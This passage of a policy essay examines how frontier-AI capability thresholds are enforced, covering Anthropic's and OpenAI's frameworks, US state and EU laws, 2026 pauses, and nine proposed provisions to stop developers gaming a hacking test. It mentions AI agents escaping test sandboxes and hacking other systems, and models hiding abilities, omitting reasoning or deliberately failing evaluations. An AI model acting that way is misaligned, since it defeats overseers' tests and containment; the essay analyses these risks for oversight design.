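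The negotiators had agreed that after a complaint of a serious breach and a few weeks of talks, UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back, whereas under ordinary Council rules a veto could have blocked them.

Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and it worked in September, though Russia and China refused to recognize the result. By then Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% for four years, against a limit of 3.67%. The United States had quit the deal in 2018, when inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its main limits. An automatic penalty still needs somebody willing to start it, and it deters much less if the other side may also punish a country that complies.

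### Officers and boards

An AI developer's own executives decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, under whatever oversight the company has set up. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". There is no commission where rivals can raise complaints with each other, as Soviet and American commissioners could in arms control.

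Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must receive it. If the company confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, and it "may" tell the public. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The policy sets no penalty for a breach.

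An outside reviewer can disagree in public, within limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list much of what it had to leave out. Outsiders never learned that much from the Standing Consultative Commission, but readers still can't tell from the unredacted material whether METR or Anthropic is right about a close call.

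### What the laws add

Three American states and the European Union now require some of what developers used to do voluntarily.

| Law | Start | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
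| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement since August 2026 | Power for the European Commission to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers |

California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds, but a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can sue. The developer can avoid liability by removing a commitment from the framework before breaking it, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

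The American fines are small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue (or €15 million, if that is more), which for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days of revenue. By Iklé's test, only the European fine could plausibly outweigh the gain from launching an important model a few weeks early. A finding against a company in California might still hurt it through bad publicity or investor lawsuits.

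The European Commission can also keep a model off the market, a power that California's law does not give the state. An early version of New York's bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its own framework required at that level. Those safeguards were meant to protect against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research.

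The Midas Project reads the passage as requiring these safeguards whenever a model is rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said they were necessary only when a model with High cyber ability also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

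OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, since a model that can hack but loses track of long tasks is less dangerous on its own. But it requires a finding that the model lacks long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no definitive test for that. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in measurements of how long a task AI can complete alone.

OpenAI wrote its framework alone, unlike the negotiators who left "heavy" undefined in 1972. It could have fixed the sentence before the release, as a critic at the advocacy group Encode also argued. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but it is unknown whether a California court would treat a safety framework the same way. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

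### The European Commission's turn

The next test may be in Brussels, where the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, Bloomberg reported on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked into other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to Euronews.

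Unlike the treaty commissions, the European Commission can decide without the consent of the company it is investigating, which can then appeal to the EU's courts. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. If they are right, the law is weakest at the stage where these agents did their damage. The Commission could still act on the models the companies sell in Europe, though it might struggle to show that an accident in a laboratory breached a rule about products.

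The reported plans concern security incidents and don't depend on whether either company judged a capability threshold correctly. No regulator has yet publicly overruled a developer on such a judgment.

### Restraint in 2026

Developers held back several models in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. No threshold required this, because Anthropic had removed hacking from its policy in February.

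OpenAI partially paused Astra in August, at least in part because it had found that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running a model. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying this pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI gave the escape, not a threshold, as the reason for the September pause. One could argue that the framework required it anyway, since an escape is good evidence that the safeguards for a Critical model weren't working, but that is an inference from the framework's purpose.

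The largest set of steps came on November 30, twenty days after Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called them "voluntary and unilateral". News reports of the announcement differed because it contained two delays. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) covers the first, which moved the start of pretraining for the next model from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covers the second, a pause in the general release of new frontier models.

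The release pause has no end date. Amodei wrote that the filters against misuse "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

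Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the months before. The company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the delay, "but far from all". If the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

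| Step | Did a written threshold require it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview (April) | No |
| OpenAI stops work on Astra that falls short of its new security controls (August) | At least in part |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing (September) | Not clearly |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (announced in November) | Apparently not |
| Anthropic pauses general releases (announced in November) | Apparently not |
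| Anthropic limits internal use of one model (announced in November) | Apparently not |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait (announced in November) | No |

Once Anthropic passes the automated-research threshold, its policy calls mainly for logging, security research, checks on its models and outside review. The policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or if every competitor with such a model has shown it is containing the risk. Amodei wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly claim "clear evidence" that no rival would soon catch up.

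The release pause is harder to classify. The policy requires filters against biological and chemical weapons to stay at least as strong as the original ones, so releasing a model that couldn't meet that standard would be a breach. But Amodei didn't specify which filters fell short, and the standard described seems higher than the one in the policy.

Amodei also didn't present the pretraining delay as a consequence of the threshold. The stated reason was to hold Anthropic "to a higher standard of safety", and no particular incident had prompted it. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the crossing in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing itself said only that Anthropic was "evaluating the implications". The crossing probably influenced a decision made so soon afterward, but Anthropic hasn't connected the two, so it could end the delay at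 any time without breaking a promise.

### How much did the pauses cost?

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, given how close the competitors are. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The model behind this figure is uncertain, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the effect. Both claims can be true, because a company can lose six weeks against its competitors while the technology as a whole is delayed by only a few days.

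Lifland rates the 14-day wait more highly. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is less impressed. He imagines six more generations of Claude before AI becomes overwhelmingly capable, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. Amodei recommends that a law start with 60 to 90 days per model, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations.

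Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, which weakens the argument that a public company can't afford to be cautious. One day's trading is weak evidence, however, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumors of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, unconfirmed by Anthropic, had been going around that weekend.

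Amodei proposes that the government, rather than wait for companies to volunteer, have the power to block a model's release and its training or use inside the company if the risk to the public is unacceptable. A defined administrative process would be meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause is warranted. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather have a government make them than the companies.

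## How could a threshold be written to resist gaming?

Better wording can't remove the judgment calls that worry Lifland, but it can settle many of them before anyone knows which answer will suit the developer. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development soon, and thinks they will choose a flawed mechanism unless someone works out a better one first.

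Suppose a developer or a legislature wanted a hacking threshold that was hard to game. Hacking is an easier place to start than automated AI research, because testers can have a model attack the same network a hundred times, whereas nobody can rerun a company's year without AI. The threshold might read:

> 1. A model reaches this threshold if, with its safeguards off, it can take control of a hardened company network from a one-line instruction in at least half of its attempts.

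The 50% is arbitrary, but the wording describes an event that people can observe and count, unlike "significant help". The wording is also narrow. Anterola and colleagues point out that models' skill at finding flaws and their skill at exploiting them improve at different rates, and cite a system of AI agents that found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. A model could do that and still fail to take over a network, so a complete framework would need a second clause for finding flaws.

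### The test

> 2. Before a model finishes training, the developer registers the software it will use around the model and a limit of at least 300 million tokens per run. Testers spend at least four weeks improving the model's performance on practice networks. They then run the test 100 times on a network that an outside tester supplies and the developer has not seen, and they count every run.

This provision is meant to prevent weak elicitation by barring the developer from leaving out a tool, stopping tests early or discarding high-scoring runs. The treaty precedent is Iraq's J-1 missile, whose short test flights showed little about its maximum range.

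The token limit is about four times what GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used on AISI's Zero Energy network. At the price AISI paid, a hundred runs of that length would cost at most about $69,000. The four weeks matter much more than that expense to a company whose rivals are a few months behind.

### The safety margin

> 3. Each year, the outside tester picks one of the developer's finished tests and repeats it on the same model. If the tester gets a higher success rate, the developer's later scores are raised by the same proportion.

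More runs can't reveal an error that affects every run, as American seismologists found when estimating the yields of Soviet nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's planned exchange of yields was meant to correct such errors, and this provision serves the same purpose for AI tests. The tester picks a completed test for the comparison so that the developer can't make a special effort on it.

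The comparison works only if the model sometimes fails the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so two teams testing it on that task would both get 100% and couldn't tell which team was better. The provision also gives outsiders access to a dangerous model without its safeguards. If they also fail to get the model's best performance, the correction will be too small.

> 4. The developer must apply the safeguards unless the test rules out a crossing with 95% confidence, after the correction in provision 3. A test that is missing or incomplete, or in which the model shows signs of holding back, does not rule out a crossing.

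Suppose the outside tester repeats an old test and gets 50% where the developer got 40%, so the developer's tests bring out only four-fifths of a model's ability. A new model exactly at the danger line, with a true success rate of 50%, would then succeed in about 40% of the developer's runs.

Bad luck could lower the score further. In 100 runs, a model that succeeds 40% of the time has a 4% chance of scoring 31 or less, and a 6% chance of scoring 32 or less. The developer can therefore rule out a crossing only if the model scores 31 or less, so safeguards become compulsory at 32, the action line. This is 18 points below the danger line, allowing 10 points for weak elicitation and 8 for chance.

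| Model's true success rate | Average in the developer's tests | Chance of safeguards with the action line at 50 | Chance of safeguards with the action line at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 24% | Under 0.1% | 4% |
| 40% | 32% | Under 0.1% | 54% |
| 50% | 40% | 3% | 96% |
| 60% | 48% | 38% | Over 99.9% |

With the margin, a model at the danger line would go without the safeguards 4% of the time, instead of 97%. But a model with a true rate of 40% would get safeguards it doesn't strictly need about half the time.

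The margin also gives a developer that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards a reason to test more thoroughly. With only ten runs, the action line would have to be 2 out of 10, and a model with a true rate of 30% would get the safeguards 73% of the time instead of 4%. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that rules against deploying dangerous models discourage companies from running tests in which a model might behave badly. Here, skipping the test doesn't help the developer, because provision 4 requires it to apply the safeguards if it runs no test.

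Other industries also use two lines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites British nuclear regulators, who treat a risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS suggested that Anthropic's original policy should similarly tie a higher safety level to the maximum risk that other industries tolerate and a lower level to the risk they broadly accept, which is usually about a hundred times smaller. These are limits on risk itself, which nobody can yet measure well for AI. The gap between them is also a policy choice, whereas the 18 points come from known errors in the test.

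### New models and old records

A margin for measurement error doesn't protect against a sudden jump like the one between OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so the timing of tests matters too.

> 5. The developer must repeat the test at least every six months, and also before using or releasing any model that scores more than five points above the last tested model on an agreed index of general capability.

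Improvement is measured from the last model tested, not the last version released. Otherwise a developer could release four versions, each four points better than the one before, and end up 16 points higher without a test. The outside tester keeps the old model's scores so that the developer isn't the only one who knows the baseline, as the Soviet Union was in the dispute over its SS-25 missile.

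Anthropic currently publishes a new risk analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed, so the company decides what is significant. A developer might try to lower its model's score on the general index to avoid a test. But it also wants customers to see how much better its new model is, which discourages it from doing this with a product, though not with a model it uses only internally.

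The main drawback is frequent testing. At Claude Mythos Preview's pace of about 44 points a year, a developer would need a new test about every six weeks, and each would take at least four weeks to prepare.

> 6. The developer keeps records of every run, including abandoned ones, for five years. Each record includes the model's written reasoning and a copy of its weights. The developer also records any training that rewarded or penalized that reasoning. When the test ends, the developer gives the outside tester a digital fingerprint of the records.

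A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. The tester can hold the code without seeing the records and later use it to check that the records haven't been changed. START's exchange of missile telemetry is the precedent. The note about training matters because a model may have learned to leave things out of its reasoning, as happened in Google's experiment.

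A fingerprint doesn't reveal tests that the developer never recorded. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, including who ran it and for how long, and that an independent auditor verify a public summary. Unrecorded tests would then show up as unexplained computing time. However, a hundred test runs use so little of a large company's computing power that an auditor could easily miss them. Keeping the records, especially the copies of the weights, also gives thieves more to steal.

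### Amendments, mistakes and disputes

> 7. An amendment that relaxes the threshold takes effect 90 days after publication and does not apply to models already in training. The developer publishes its verdict on each current model under both the old and the new wording. A new interpretation counts as an amendment.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. When a company publishes neither a change log nor its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment. Anthropic publishes a change log but doesn't have to give advance notice of changes.

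A case from spring 2026 shows what two verdicts would add. Anterola and colleagues report that in April, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons if one took its threshold "at face value". Anthropic called this a very literal reading that didn't match the risks it had in mind, concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, and reworded the threshold in May. The new wording may well have been better, but provision 7 would have required Anthropic to announce the change and disclose that Opus 4.7 arguably crossed the old threshold and didn't cross the new one.

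The provision includes its last sentence because the commission for the 2015 Iran deal approved exemptions in secret and described them as applications of the deal. The provision's drawback is that a badly written threshold stays in force for three more months, which is a long time in AI, although stricter rules can take effect at once.

> 8. Up to two mistakes a year in following the test protocol do not count as breaches if the developer reports each within 14 days and neither could have lowered the success rate by more than two points.

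Without some tolerance, a developer would have a reason to hide small mistakes. The "whoops" clause for nuclear tests excused "slight" breaches but gave no figure. Stating a figure makes it easier to limit the damage from abuse. A developer that deliberately lowered its score by two points would raise the chance of missing a model at the danger line from 4% to about 9%. Moving the action line from 32 to 30 would bring that chance back to about 4%, but would cause more false alarms.

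> 9. An outside body named in the framework settles disputes about the result or the wording within 30 days and publishes its reasons. The safeguards stay on until it decides. The developer may not choose or dismiss its members.

The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years, partly because the treaty's commission could act only when both sides agreed. Under provision 9, a developer that drags out a dispute must keep the safeguards in place until the dispute ends.

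Anthropic already bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company and asks them to comment within 30 days. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to its oversight trust's approval, and they can't overrule the company. Its recommendations for the industry go further, arguing that third parties should probably decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

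A referee can be wrong or favor one company over another, and it needs some power to make developers comply. Anterola and colleagues describe their own shared threshold as verifiable now but not yet enforceable, because no existing body has the authority to enforce it. California's SB 53 could partly fill this gap, because a developer that put these nine provisions in its own framework would have to follow them. But the developer could still amend the framework, and no court has ruled on whether the 90-day delay in provision 7 would bind a developer that wrote it into its own framework.

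### Other proposals

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much less specific than these provisions. Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it relies on its "strong argument" standard instead. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good assessment. It also suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with lighter duties, may be sensible for automated research. One way to do this would be to set an action line below the danger line.

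Amodei's outline for a federal law, published on November 30, 2026, relies on outsiders more than on precise thresholds. It would require risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the law, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This would give a developer a reason not to game a threshold even if it could do so undetected, because passing the test wouldn't protect it in court.

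Of the proposals, a waiting period departs furthest from a capability threshold. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day wait could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Those estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

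Starting the wait doesn't require showing that a model is dangerous, which removes most of the disputes about testing. But someone still has to decide whether the model is "significantly" more capable. A developer could split one large improvement into several small ones unless the rule added them up, as provision 5 does.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers limits that don't depend on a finding of danger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the US government:

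- a temporary pause on improving the best models
- a requirement that companies spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, which leaves 5% for everything else
- a ban on using models for AI research until about nine months after they finish training
- a cap on total risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors judging compliance

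They consider the last option the best in principle and the hardest to carry out. Even if a company complied perfectly, 1% a month would add up to about 11% over a year. The assessors would also have to estimate a probability for which there is no track record, and a company could game the cap by persuading them.

Larsen and Dean would cap the share of computing power that goes to making AI more capable, and estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. In their example, a company starts at 64%. A company could try to get under the cap by relabeling capability research as safety research. Larsen and Dean try to prevent this by counting any work that improves capabilities, but admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline.

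Westover compares waiting for a finding of danger to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected. Companies that promise to stop later are also harder to believe than companies that slow down now. The nine provisions partly address the risk of braking too late, since the action line comes before the danger line, but they don't make the promises more believable. However, a delay that applies to all new models doesn't help a company determine which of them need stronger protection against hackers, so combining the delay with a capability threshold could be useful.

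*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers act as if they had written their commitments in 2020. The essay argues that people would then have promised to pause if an AI behaved deceptively, escaped containment in a toy example or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models have now done or nearly done all of these things, so developers should pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and developers put them in place. This approach would counter the tendency to get used to each new ability and move the threshold. But nobody can establish what developers would have promised in 2020, and some of those promises might have been mistakes. The essay's more practical suggestion is to act when a system looks "potentially dangerous, not definitely dangerous", which provision 4 turns into a calculation.

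### Objections to the nine provisions

Fixed tests go out of date, as Zero Energy already has for OpenAI's newest models, which is a good reason to fix the procedure but not the network. The outside tester could build a harder network while the old one still works, and run the same models on both to compare the scores. Building one takes months, so the tester would have to start early. The tester would also need more than one danger line. Anterola and colleagues propose a series, from assisted attacks to autonomous attacks on hardened targets.

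A developer that knows the test can train its model to score higher or lower on it. Training for a lower score is the greater worry here, because a higher score would bring the safeguards sooner. Keeping the network secret until the test makes both kinds of training harder, and Lifland and colleagues recommend private benchmarks for the same reason. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the test is any good while it is in use. The tester could publish each network after retiring it, so that researchers could find mistakes later.

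More runs would reduce the false alarms. With 400 runs instead of 100, the action line in the example rises from 32% to 36%. A model with a true rate of 40% then gets unnecessary safeguards about 5% of the time, down from 54%. The extra runs would cost roughly $200,000, probably far less than a few weeks of unnecessary monitoring. They wouldn't shrink the 10 points for weak elicitation, because only better testing can do that.

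Disclosure can help rivals and attackers, but the public doesn't need to see everything that the outside tester and the referee see. A developer could publish the score, the number of runs, the action line and the verdict while keeping the prompts, software and attack methods secret. This would still reveal roughly how good the model is at hacking, though companies that advertise their models already reveal much of that.

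The provisions offer little protection against a model that fails on purpose without leaving a sign. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 60%, well above the danger line, and deliberately fails 40% of its runs. Its average in the developer's tests would drop from 48% to about 29%, and it would trigger the safeguards only about 27% of the time, instead of almost always. A wider margin could catch this model, but only if somebody knew how often it was failing on purpose. An auditor who trained a copy of the model further might find out, which is a reason to keep the weights as provision 6 requires.
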